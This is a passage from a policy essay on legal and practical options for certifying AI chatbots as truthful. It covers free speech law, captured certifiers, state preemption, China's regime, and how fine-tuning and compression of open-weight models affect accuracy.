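The government has more freedom when it spends its own money, but *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) limits that freedom. Congress had funded groups that fought HIV abroad only if they adopted a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could decide what its money paid for but couldn't use the funding to control what the groups said outside the programme.

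An agency can therefore require that the chatbot its staff use be certified, but it would have a weak legal case if it also told the developer to change the version sold to the public. In the earlier example, Model D's developer preferred to improve only a separate government version. Free speech law would probably protect that choice, even though it leaves the public with the worse model.

### Licensing

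A deployment licence is the riskiest option because it resembles a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it allowed states to review films in advance only if the censor decided quickly, went to court to stop a film and proved there that the law didn't protect it. A truthfulness licence would instead make the developer prove its model's accuracy before launch.

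Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask readers to imagine a government agency that ordered newspapers to change their editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer. The comparison is persuasive for a general chatbot that discusses politics and history, but less so for software sold to diagnose illnesses, some of which the FDA already reviews as a medical device. A licence limited to diagnostic software would have a much better chance of surviving a court challenge.

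Licences are easier to justify under European law. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but expressly lets states license broadcasters, and it allows proportionate restrictions to protect health or other people's reputations. A chatbot licence would therefore have to be proportionate, but courts wouldn't start with a strong presumption against it.

Article 10 still protects unpopular claims. Swiss courts had banned a researcher, Hans Ulrich Hertel, from saying that microwaved food was dangerous. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights found that the ban violated his rights, although he held a minority view. Switzerland's highest court then narrowed the ban to let him make the claim if he mentioned that opinions differed.

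### How politics could distort the test

Evans and colleagues worry that a body that certifies truth could become a tool for propaganda or censorship. A governing party could appoint sympathetic examiners who mark an awkward but true claim as false. Later examiners may follow the precedent, or rely on AI judges that were certified for agreeing with it, so the error could outlast the government that caused it. A certifier could also require whole models to be "brainwashed", which goes further than an adjudicator censoring particular claims.

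A standard can also entrench honest mistakes. In March 2020 the World Health Organization stated as fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. A certifier that spring might well have counted the claim that it was airborne as a negligent falsehood, because most comparable systems would have followed the official advice.

A strict limit makes manipulation easier. Suppose a model passes if it makes no more than 40 negligent falsehoods in 10,000 claims, and Model B would typically make 20. If a captured certifier used just 50 of the 10,000 claims (0.5%) for loaded political questions and marked half of Model B's answers to them as false, the total would rise to about 45 and the model would fail. How much that matters depends on how binding the certificate is.

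| Degree of obligation | What a captured certifier could do to Model B |
|---|---|
| Voluntary label | Refuse it a mark, which another certifier might still give |
| Protected claim | Stop its developer from calling it truthful |
| Compulsory disclosure | Make its developer publish a misleading score |
| Purchase condition | Cost its developer the government's business |
| Deployment licence | Take it off the market |

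### Testing the safeguards

Evans and colleagues would penalise only egregious falsehoods. This protects ordinary disagreement, but somebody still has to decide which falsehoods are egregious. The COVID-19 example shows that a confident official consensus can be wrong. The certifier could reduce the risk by publishing results for each subject, so that outsiders would notice if Model B's falsehoods all came from 50 political questions.

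They would also let a model state almost any view with a suitable caveat. For example, a model could say that the virus might be airborne but that health authorities disagreed. This is close to the compromise in Hertel's case and is probably the most useful safeguard, because it keeps minority views in circulation. But the caveat would make a correct claim sound less certain than the official mistake it contradicted. Evans and colleagues also suggest that a model may need to state the consensus whenever it disagrees with it. If a US law required this on controversial subjects, developers could cite *NIFLA* and object that the government was compelling their speech.

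Another proposal is to have several certifiers and several standards, some stricter than others. The strictest might certify only models that largely avoid controversial statements, and a looser one might allow opinions with caveats. Developers could then choose how much a model may say, but buyers might not notice which standard it had met.

Whether extra certifiers help depends on how many must approve a model. Suppose each of three certifiers independently has a 10% chance of capture. If a model needs only one approval, the chance that all three are captured and can block it is 0.1%, but there is a 27% chance that at least one is captured and could pass a favoured but inaccurate model. If a model needs all three approvals, the chance that at least one certifier is captured and can block it is 27%. These figures assume independence, which would not hold if one government department accredited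 all three, as the USDA does with organic certifiers.

Evans and colleagues also want certifiers to treat many judgements as provisional and reconsider them when new evidence appears, instead of relying on precedent. This works well for a label, which a certifier can restore quickly. If developers needed a licence to operate, one might be out of business by the time the certifier admitted its mistake.

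### The dispute over "truth-seeking"

The US order against "woke AI" sets a truth-seeking test for models the government buys, and it has already provoked an argument over who decides what is true. The administration justifies the test mainly by saying that developers had sacrificed accuracy to social goals. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, America's founders and Vikings in images. Google had paused Gemini's images of people in 2024 after similar errors, so the complaint had some basis. The order says that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but shouldn't buy ones that put ideology before accuracy. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, described the aim as increasing trust in AI.

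Critics reply that the test is itself political. The order names "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism" as objectionable ideas, all associated with the left. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government buys. They object much more strongly to applying similar ideas to the whole market, and say a future government could use the same power over climate science or vaccine safety.

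They also argue that developers have no neutral version of a model to return to. A newly trained model imitates patterns in text, and people have to make value judgements to turn it into a useful assistant. An IAPP opinion article similarly says that truth doesn't emerge from AI systems unless humans intervene. These arguments are a good answer to anyone who thinks that removing "ideology" would automatically leave the truth.

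But the three groups go too far when they call the idea of accuracy incoherent for a language model as a whole. They accept that individual facts in its answers can be right or wrong, so an examiner can count the wrong ones. The count depends on which questions the examiner asks, so political bias could enter through that choice.

### State laws and "truthful outputs"

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to limit state AI laws. The order claims that Colorado's AI Act, a law against discrimination by automated systems, might force models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the agency's ban on deceptive practices preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

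The accusation against Colorado is only sometimes plausible. Suppose a lender's model correctly estimates that an applicant has a 12% chance of defaulting. A law that required the model to report 8% would make it less accurate. Accuracy would not fall if the law instead required the developer to choose the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models, or regulated which applicants the lender must accept.

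The FTC had 90 days but didn't publish its proposal until July 2026. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the proposal's central claim, that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for "truthful and accurate outputs". A company that secretly steers its model towards other goals may therefore deceive them. Spencer Fane (2026) says ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception, but overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes could. The FTC also said that a law like Colorado's is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

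This preemption argument looks weak. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deception by being open about its model's aims. A developer could then satisfy both governments by obeying the state law and telling its customers so. The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours markets over regulation, likewise says that state AI laws don't usually make it impossible to obey the FTC Act. It also doubts that the major developers have promised consumers enough to support a deception case. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds no meaningful argument for preemption in the statement. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version of its statement by early December 2026.

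The courts haven't decided the question either. xAI challenged the Colorado law in April 2026, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. The Justice Department joined on xAI's side, but it argued about equal protection, not truthful outputs. LawFuel reports that a magistrate judge then paused enforcement at both sides' request, so there was no ruling on the merits. In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

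A state that required truthfulness certificates could face the same accusation. If its certifier judged a statement false and the federal government considered it true, the federal government could accuse the state of altering truthful outputs. The federal government would have little to object to if the certificate covered only drug doses and tax deadlines.

### Accuracy and political control in China

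In China, one filing covers both accuracy and politics. The Interim Measures of 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and their list of banned content includes both false and harmful information and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Officials can therefore reject a model for political reasons under the same procedure they use to check it for falsehoods, and an outsider who sees only the filing number can't tell what requirements the model had to meet.

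Refusals are an even easier way to control a chatbot. DeepSeek's chatbot, one of the filed services, became known in 2025 for refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A model that says nothing about them makes no false claim. China's test limits refusals, but the limit offers no protection if politically sensitive questions are on the list of those a model should refuse.

In China, political control was an aim from the start rather than something politicians later imposed on a neutral accuracy test, so its experience is weak evidence that a truthfulness certificate would lead to censorship elsewhere. It is still a good reason to keep the certificate separate from any other approval and to publish the test questions afterwards, including those a model may refuse.

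### Keeping to uncontroversial subjects

A certificate could avoid much of the political risk by covering only subjects such as medicine doses, tax deadlines and product specifications. Politicians would gain little from controlling answers on these subjects, and US courts would be more likely to see a published score as factual and uncontroversial.

But someone has to decide which subjects are uncontroversial, and expert agreement is a better rule than the absence of dispute. Excluding every disputed subject would reward anyone willing to keep a dispute going. In the 1950s, for example, tobacco companies could have kept the dangers of smoking out of the test by denying them. A certifier who relied on expert agreement in March 2020 might have included the claim that COVID-19 wasn't airborne, but could have corrected the mistake when the evidence changed.

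The restriction would also leave out some of the most damaging falsehoods, including most of the false news claims that NewsGuard tests. Suppose a model makes 2 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims on certified subjects and 30 per 1,000 on current events, which are not tested. If a tenth of the claims a user reads are about current events and the rest are on certified subjects, more than 60% of the negligent falsehoods they read will be about current events. Users who trust the mark on every subject could be worse off than if there were no mark.

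A certifier could still test some claims about a controversy without judging the controversy itself. For example, it could check whether a model correctly reports what a survey of economists found about minimum wages and employment, without deciding whether minimum wages reduce employment. Evans and colleagues compare a model that reports on controversies this way to a knowledgeable journalist. The model could still mislead people by choosing only the surveys that suited one side, though users could ask it for the others.

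## Deciding what happens to uncertified and open-weight systems

Many systems will never be certified, even if the certificate covers only a few subjects. The default rule for these systems depends on how much the law requires, ranging from free sale under a voluntary label to exclusion from the market under a deployment licence. If disclosure is compulsory, the law needs a penalty for developers who don't publish a score, such as a fine or a prominent notice that they have published no result.

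### Failed, never applied, or nobody to apply

A system can lack a certificate for three reasons. It may have failed the test, as Model D did. It may come from a small developer who never applied because of the price, even though the model is as accurate as Model B. Or it may have nobody to apply for it, as when a hobbyist merges two open-weight models, posts the result under a pseudonym and stops maintaining it.

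A public register could list separately the models that failed a test, those that were never tested, and those without a maintainer. A failed test is good evidence that a model is inaccurate, and much stronger evidence than a missing test. A model without a maintainer may still be accurate, but nobody will correct its errors.

But publishing failures makes applying riskier. Model C, which is exactly at the limit, fails a test of 10,000 claims about 46% of the time, so its developer may prefer to leave it untested if certification is optional. The certifier could allow a second attempt with new questions before publishing a failure, which would cut Model C's chance of failing to 21%. A model with an actual rate of 5 would then pass about 16% of the time instead of 9%, but Model D would still almost never pass.

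If certification works as a licence, small developers need time to get certified and perhaps a subsidised test. An abandoned model has no developer to fine or help, so any duty has to fall on the people who run it.

### Why open weights are the hard case

A certificate covers one set of model weights, run with particular instructions, tools and settings. A company that hosts its own model controls all of these, and the certifier knows whom to contact. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further (fine-tuning), shrink it to run on cheaper hardware (compression) or give it new instructions, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

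An open-weight model is easier to certify in one respect. A downloaded file, unlike a hosted model, stays the same, so anybody can retest the exact version that passed. But old copies keep running after the certificate expires. If the certifier discovers that the model makes a dangerous error about a drug, the developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people download it.

Nobody can count all the copies of open-weight models in use, since a downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer. Some deployments are large. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a permanent service at University Hospital Bonn that runs open-weight models on the hospital's own servers for more than 10,000 employees. Using a cloud service such as ChatGPT would have meant sending data outside the hospital network. A rule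 that excluded open-weight models could leave such a hospital with no comparable tool.

The loss would be harder to justify if open models are nearly as accurate as closed ones. In *Benchmarking and Adapting On-Device LLMs for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a fine-tuned open model, Qwen3.5-35B, got 87.9% of diagnoses right, compared with 89.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The open model's 95% confidence interval ran from 82.8% to 91.7%, so the test didn't show that either was more accurate. OpenAI has since released stronger models. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found a wider gap among 15 older models. The nine proprietary models hallucinated at an average rate of 62.6%, and the six open ones at 72.5%. Those rates come from red-teaming, which looks for a model's weak points, so they are a poor guide to everyday use.

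### What fine-tuning does to accuracy

Even a change of tone can make a model less truthful. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content, then fine-tuned five models on the result. On questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. On the medical questions, they were 8.6 points higher.

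The damage mostly did not show up on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Only the smallest model scored noticeably lower, and on just one of the two tests. Training two of the models to sound cold did little harm and sometimes reduced errors, so the warm style seems to be the cause rather than fine-tuning itself. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

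The average increase was about 60% of the original error rate. If the same proportion applied to the invented models, Model B would go from 2 to 3.2 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims and stay within the limit, while Model C would go from 4 to 6.4.

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned small models on 8,000 facts the models could already recall and 8,000 they couldn't. Accuracy on other facts the models could recall beforehand peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points, but it stayed stable when the training included no new facts. Accuracy fell most where new names resembled existing ones. After being trained on the claim that a fictional city called Bergadena was in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

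A clinic that taught a model its new drug list might therefore damage the model's knowledge of other drugs, and wouldn't notice if it tested the model only on that list. The loss is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues cut it to about 2 points by penalising the model when its outputs differed too much from those of an earlier version.

Fine-tuning for medicine sometimes helps. It substantially improved Qwen3.5-35B's diagnoses, and *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* found that Google's MedGemma hallucinated less than Gemma 3, the general model it builds on. But *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found no advantage for medical models in answering questions about 183 patients' records. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026), general models beat medical ones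 of the same size on every type of medical image, but one of the two comparisons was between different model families, so that one doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. A certifier can't assume a medical version is better or worse than the original without testing it.

### What compression does

The most common form of compression is quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (Fu, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge whether statements are true or false. With the usual 16 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 8B judged 97% of simple statements correctly. Two 4-bit versions scored 95% and 97%, but two 2-bit versions scored only 85% and 68%. The larger 70B model's accuracy fell only from 98% to 97% with 2 bits.

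The number of bits alone isn't a reliable guide to how quantization affects a model's accuracy. One 4-bit method cut Qwen 2.5 14B's accuracy on statements joined by "and" from 92% to 74%, while another raised it slightly.

Pruning, which deletes parts of the model, can do more damage. In *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), removing about 43% of Qwen3-8B's parameters cut its accuracy on factual questions from 50.6% to 25.2% with a new method and to 1.3% with a standard one. In *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), Yamaguchi, Palucha and colleagues had better results with models made up of many specialised parts. When they kept the parts most useful for biomedicine, moderate pruning didn't immediately make the models less reliable on biomedical tasks, but both usefulness and reliability fell quickly on other subjects. A certificate for such a model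 would have to cover only the subject it was pruned for.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that a pruned model may pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it when asked the same question directly. Chatbot users rarely supply a list of possible answers, so a certifier should test with open questions.

A compressed model can get the same score as its original while answering different questions correctly. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different questions right. These differences don't affect a certificate that states only an error rate, but they matter to a pharmacist who has checked the original's answers about the most dangerous drugs and assumes that the compressed copy will repeat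 them.

Singh also shows how many questions it takes to prove that two versions have nearly the same accuracy. For an 80% chance of success when the true rates are equal, the number is about 6.2 × *d* / *m*², where *d* is the share of questions that only one version gets right and *m* is the largest acceptable difference. If *d* is 4 in 1,000 for Model C and a compressed copy, and the certifier will accept a difference of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 25,000 questions if it asked both versions the same ones, or about 49,000 if it tested them on separate questions.

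### Certifying the deployer, with a fingerprint for unmodified copies

Any of these changes can alter a model's accuracy, so the simplest rule is that whoever offers a model to users must certify the version they offer. This is the rule already suggested for the travel agency that adds its own documents to Model B. It also works for abandoned models, because somebody still has to run them.

A deployer who hasn't changed the model shouldn't have to repeat the developer's test. To make unchanged copies identifiable, the certificate can list the model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the model's files. Changing a single parameter produces a different string, and there is no known practical way to make a different file that matches. Anyone who downloads the model can calculate the string and compare it with the certificate. The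 Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing model files in 2025, so much of the technology already exists.

Converting a model's files to another format changes its fingerprint, even if its answers stay the same. The certifier could partly solve this by testing popular compressed versions and listing their fingerprints too. Fu and colleagues found that telling a model to lie could override its truthful behaviour. Those instructions wouldn't alter the fingerprint, so the certificate has to specify the permitted instructions and settings. People who use a model through someone else's website can't check which file the server is running.

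Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, propose certifying a compressed model one decision at a time. The compressed copy handles the decisions it makes with a wide enough margin and passes the rest to the full model. They set the margin to keep the copy's disagreements with the full model within an error rate the user chooses. Most decisions don't need the full model, but the user must have access to it for the others. The copy will also repeat the full model's mistakes, because the method measures agreement between the two models without checking whether their answers are true.

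### Exempting free software

Several existing rules treat open models more leniently. Vought's memo M-26-04 exempts language models that agencies get under a free open-source licence, but a footnote says agencies should still have procedures to check such models against the truth-seeking order's principles before using them.

This moves the work from a seller to an agency that may have no expert testers. But a fairly small check can catch bad models. Suppose an office checks 1,000 claims and rejects any model that makes six or more negligent falsehoods. It would reject Model E nearly every time, Model D about 81% of the time, Model C 21% of the time, and Model B 2% of the time. The memo doesn't specify how many questions to ask or what threshold to use, so an agency could do far less and still say it had been diligent.

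The General Services Administration's contract clause draws a finer distinction, between fully open and open-weight models. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a fully open model's parameters, code and training data are all public, while an open-weight model's parameters are public but its training code and data are not. Will reports that contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, but there is no such exception for open-weight models. This distinction may make sense for foreign control, because outsiders can search public training data for signs of tampering. It would be a poor basis for a truthfulness exemption, because an examiner needs only a model's answers to test whether it is truthful.

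The June draft caused a dispute over who should be responsible for an open model. Will describes Nvidia's objection that the publisher of a free model may have no relationship with the government and never receive its data. Such a publisher couldn't meet the draft's requirements, so the rule would in effect have excluded its model. The contractors' group PSC (2026) likewise called the obligations on open-weight developers unworkable. Nvidia also cited a letter defending open weights that it had signed with more than 230 other companies. Nvidia has a commercial interest, because people who run their own models need chips, but its objection is sound. The final clause puts duties on subcontractors only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. A truthfulness rule could similarly put the duty on whoever supplies answers to users.

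The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Developers of open general-purpose models can also skip some technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. This second exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act treats as a systemic risk.

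Guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 also cover when someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties. As a rough guide, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Ibrahim and colleagues made models much less accurate by training them on 1,617 conversations, which would fall far below that threshold. The amount of computation is therefore a bad way to decide when a truthfulness certificate lapses.

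The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of software and connected devices, has a more useful structure. People who contribute to open-source software without selling it have no duties. An organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine it. A company that sells a product with open-source parts has all the duties, including checking those parts. The Commission may also set up voluntary programmes that developers, users or third parties could use to assess open-source software.

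Applied to truthfulness, this approach would exempt hobbyists but require an organisation that maintains a popular model to publish known errors and warn users about them. Companies that offer the model to the public would need the certificate. A voluntary programme would also let a group of hospitals pay to test a free model that its developer had no reason to certify.

### Walled gardens

Even if the law doesn't restrict uncertified models, private platforms may exclude them. These include app stores and, for open-weight models, cloud providers, download sites such as Hugging Face and the software hospitals use for patient records. Evans and colleagues describe an industry-led system in which large technology companies would set their own truthfulness standards and create bodies to certify compliance.

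A download site could compare each file's fingerprint with the register and show whether the model was certified, modified or untested. Banning untested files would achieve little, because people could share them elsewhere. A medical records system has more influence over which models clinics use. If it gave only certified models access to patient records, an uncertified model would be much less useful to a clinic.

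One advantage of walled gardens is that a platform can act without a new law. Another is that users who dislike its rules can often go elsewhere, but this is also the main weakness of walled gardens, since someone determined to use Model E can download it and run it offline.

### A clinic with its own version

Suppose Model B is a certified open-weight model. A clinic downloads it, fine-tunes it on the clinic's letters and treatment guidelines, and compresses it to run on one machine. Each of the clinic's 50 staff reads 50 factual claims from the model a day, 250 days a year, so together they read 625,000 claims a year. If the changes raise the rate of negligent falsehoods from 2 to 6 per 1,000 claims, the staff will read 3,750 negligent falsehoods a year instead of 1,250.

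The certificate doesn't cover the clinic's version, so Model B's developer shouldn't have to certify that version. If anyone has to certify it, the clinic does.

| Degree of obligation | What the clinic must do | If nobody certifies its version |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | Nothing | It may keep using the model without the mark |
| Protected claim | Get a certificate only if it wants to call its version truthful | It may keep using the model but not the word |
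| Compulsory disclosure | Publish a score, if the rule covers internal tools | It may keep using the model if it publishes the score |
| Purchase condition | Get a certificate if an insurer or government that pays for its care demands one | It loses that payer or goes back to Model B |
| Deployment licence | Get a licence for its version | It must stop using that version and could go back to Model B |

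A full test would cost $250,000, or $5,000 for each member of staff. If, as assumed earlier, one negligent falsehood in 10,000 leads to a $20,000 insurance claim, the extra 2,500 falsehoods would cost about $5,000 a year. Medical mistakes may well cost more, but they would have to cost 50 times as much for the test to pay for itself in a year.

The clinic could do a much cheaper test by comparing its version with Model B. Suppose it puts 10,000 factual questions to both, and software finds that 500 answers differ in substance. Checking those answers at five minutes each takes about 42 hours, or $2,500 if staff time costs $60 an hour. If the clinic's version adds 45 falsehoods and corrects 5, its rate is 4 per 1,000 higher than Model B's. Adding this to Model B's certified rate of 2 per 1,000 gives 6, which is over the limit. The estimate depends on the certified rate, which may not apply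 to the clinic's questions.

The comparison should include the reasons the model gives. *When Quantization Preserves Accuracy but Not Evidence* (2026) warns that a compressed medical model may still give the right answer but offer different evidence for it. A doctor who relied on that evidence could be misled even if the clinic had checked the answer and found it unchanged.

Clinics could also share one version. If a medical association fine-tuned Model B, certified the result and published its fingerprint, 50 clinics could split the $250,000 and pay $5,000 each. Each clinic could keep its own letters and guidelines in a separate database for the model to search, without altering the certified weights. Those documents could introduce errors, so each clinic would need a small check of its own.

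The table leaves out a problem with enforcement. A regulator can test a public chatbot from outside, but not a model inside a clinic's network. The regulator would have to inspect the clinic or rely on complaints, so a clinic could easily ignore a licence rule. Under a voluntary label, the greater risk is that staff who know Model B has a certificate may mistakenly assume it covers their version. Any certificate for an open-weight model should therefore state that it lapses when someone changes the weights.

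### Favouring large developers or leaving a loophole

Any mandate could favour large closed developers, partly because they can certify one hosted model for all their customers, while each adapted version of an open model might need its own test. If 1,000 clinics each adapt an open model and every version needs a full test, the total cost is $250 million. Many clinics would rent a closed model instead and lose the freedom to adapt their own, even if their versions were accurate.

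The opposite worry is that developers will use any exemption to avoid the rule. Model E's developer could publish the weights under a free licence while a sister company sold access to the model. If the exemption depended on the licence, the sister company could sell that access without a test, even though the model makes 16 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims. US grain fraudsters similarly carried on through brokers who were exempt from organic certification. Will also reports that White House officials plan to review only closed models for security risks, at least for now. Exempting all open models from a truthfulness test would give a developer who expected to fail it a reason to release the weights.

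The loophole is easier to fix. The law can exempt publishing weights but not offering a model to the public, so the sister company would need a certificate as soon as it opened its website. People who run Model E at home would remain exempt. Friedman's argument for letting people take their own risks is strongest for them and weaker for the clinic, because the clinic's patients don't choose the model.

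Better drafting can't remove the advantage of large closed developers, because someone has to pay to test adapted versions of open-weight models. Shared versions and cheap comparisons with a certified original would reduce the cost, and public money could cover some of the rest. Without these measures, a deployment licence would probably push many small organisations towards closed models. A voluntary label or protected claim would put much less pressure on them, because they could keep using an adapted model without a certificate.

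## Choosing an option for a given use, and tightening it later

The right degree of obligation depends on what people use a system for, so a government should choose it separately for each use. It can work through six questions in order: how much harm a falsehood does, whether users can detect it, whether the test is reliable enough to carry legal weight, whether good developers would certify their systems even if they didn't have to, whether anyone can control the supply of uncertified systems, and who would have the power to define truth.

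The main reason to impose a mandatory requirement is serious harm that users can't detect. However serious the harm, there is reason to choose a weaker option if the test is unreliable, the supply of AI systems can't be controlled, or the certifier can't be trusted.

### Six questions

The first factor to consider is harm, because if it is low enough, the other factors don't affect the choice. In the earlier example, Model D's developer could cut its rate from 8 to 4 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims for $10 a year per customer. Someone who reads 50 claims a day would then read 73 fewer falsehoods a year, so the improvement is worth making if the average falsehood does at least 14 cents of harm. If the harm is well below that, a voluntary label is enough. If it is higher, the choice depends on whether the damage can be repaired. A court or complaints body can restore a lost payment, so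 compulsory disclosure or a purchase condition may be sufficient. A fatal overdose is irreversible, which favours a deployment licence because it requires a check before launch.

Users who notice an error before acting on it can protect themselves. A programmer who runs a command that doesn't exist sees an error message within seconds, so they need at most a label. Someone who asks about a drug interaction gets no such warning. A regulator could test how well users notice errors by giving them answers with known errors and counting how many they catch. If they catch few and also ignore missing labels, it is better to use an option that doesn't depend on their attention, such as a purchase condition set by an expert buyer, or a licence. In the earlier example, banning a less truthful free model was worthwhile once high-stakes users made up 22% of all users, or 36% if a label had already corrected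 half of their mistakes.

A test can be precise enough for a label but not for a ban. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Suppose a certifier's choice of questions can move a model's measured rate by up to a quarter in either direction. Model C, with a true rate of 4, could score anywhere from 3 to 5, and a larger sample of similar questions wouldn't fix this. If a licence had a limit of 4, whether Model C passed would depend on which questions the certifier chose. A limit of 11 could still work. Leaving chance aside, Model D would always pass, with a score of at most 10, and Model E would always fail, with at least 12. An imprecise test is therefore better suited to a voluntary label or a licence that excludes only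 the worst models.

If the developers of accurate models would certify them voluntarily, compulsion mostly adds cost, and a protected claim is enough to stop other developers from imitating them. If they wouldn't, a subsidy helps when the test is too expensive, and compulsory disclosure helps when buyers don't notice a missing mark. Compulsion may only need to be temporary, because the same models and prices can lead to either wide or patchy certification, depending on what buyers expect.

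A licence also achieves little if people can easily get uncertified systems elsewhere, for example by downloading a model or using a foreign website. A protected claim is more realistic in that case, because it only restricts what sellers say. If a single buyer or platform decides what people use, it can require certification.

The power to define truth comes last because it can override the other considerations. If a statute or settled expert knowledge supplies the right answers, and politicians can't replace the examiners, the stricter options are acceptable. If the certifier would have to rule on political disputes, a voluntary label with several competing certifiers is safer, because a captured certifier could only refuse a mark.

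### Three uses

The table applies the questions to a general writing and search assistant, a medical advice assistant for the public, and a chatbot that a government agency uses to answer questions about benefits.

| Question | Writing and search | Medical advice | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm does a falsehood do? | Usually little | Sometimes severe and permanent | Lost payments, often recoverable |
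| Can users detect it? | Often in writing, less often in search | Rarely | Often only after a refusal |
| Is the test reliable? | On some subjects | For doses, less so for open-ended advice | Mostly, because the rules are written down |
| Would good developers certify anyway? | Those with business customers | Some | Yes, to win the contract |
| Can anyone control uncertified supply? | No | Only for products sold as medical | Yes |
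| Who would define truth? | Nobody that all sides trust | Medical experts | The law, as courts interpret it |
| Suggested option | Voluntary label and a protected phrase | Compulsory disclosure, then a licence | Purchase condition |

Suppose one in every 10,000 falsehoods from the writing and search assistant costs somebody $500. The average harm is then 5 cents per falsehood, well below 14 cents. A voluntary label covering uncontroversial subjects would be enough, with the phrase "certified truthful" reserved for systems that pass certification.

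People would mainly disagree here about whether to count the gradual damage to society that worries Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Anyone who puts that damage at another 10 cents per falsehood gets a total of 15 cents and has a reasonable case for compulsory disclosure.

The medical assistant is the strongest candidate for a licence. A certifier can check doses and drug interactions against reference works, but advice about symptoms may depend on something the user forgot to mention. It would make sense to require published scores for a few years and introduce a licence only once certifiers usually agreed with one another. The licence would cover only products sold for medical advice.

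Such a licence could still lead people to read more falsehoods. Suppose it removes a free medical assistant that makes 8 negligent falsehoods per 1,000 claims. Some of its users switch to a licensed product that makes 2, and the rest ask a general chatbot that makes 16 on medical subjects. If more than 43% choose the chatbot, these users will read more falsehoods overall than before. People who expect most users to buy the licensed product or see a doctor will therefore favour the licence, while those who expect them to use whatever is free will prefer disclosure. A trial in one region could show which expectation is right, though it wouldn't persuade people who agree with Friedman that adults should be free to take the risk.

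The agency can put the condition in its contract for the benefits chatbot without a new law. Suppose 500,000 people a year each read 20 claims from the chatbot. Cutting its rate of negligent falsehoods from 8 to 4 per 1,000 claims would prevent 40,000 of them a year. If one in 50 of these would have cost a family $600, the cut would save 800 families a total of $480,000, nearly twice the $250,000 price of a full test.

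The agency shouldn't run the test itself, because it saves money when the chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify. A public auditor could run it instead, using questions from organisations that help claimants. The certificate should lapse whenever the benefit rules change in a way that affects the answers.

Some people would want a firmer rule, since an agency in a hurry could waive its own condition. A legislature could forbid agencies to use an uncertified benefits chatbot, which would amount to a licence for this one use. Others might care more about making the agency honour what its chatbot says. An agency that had to pay people who lost money by relying on a wrong answer would have a strong reason to buy an accurate system.

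### How security labels for devices developed

A government can choose one option now and change it later. The United Kingdom, Singapore and the United States all started with voluntary schemes for the security of internet-connected devices, such as cameras and routers, but got very different results.

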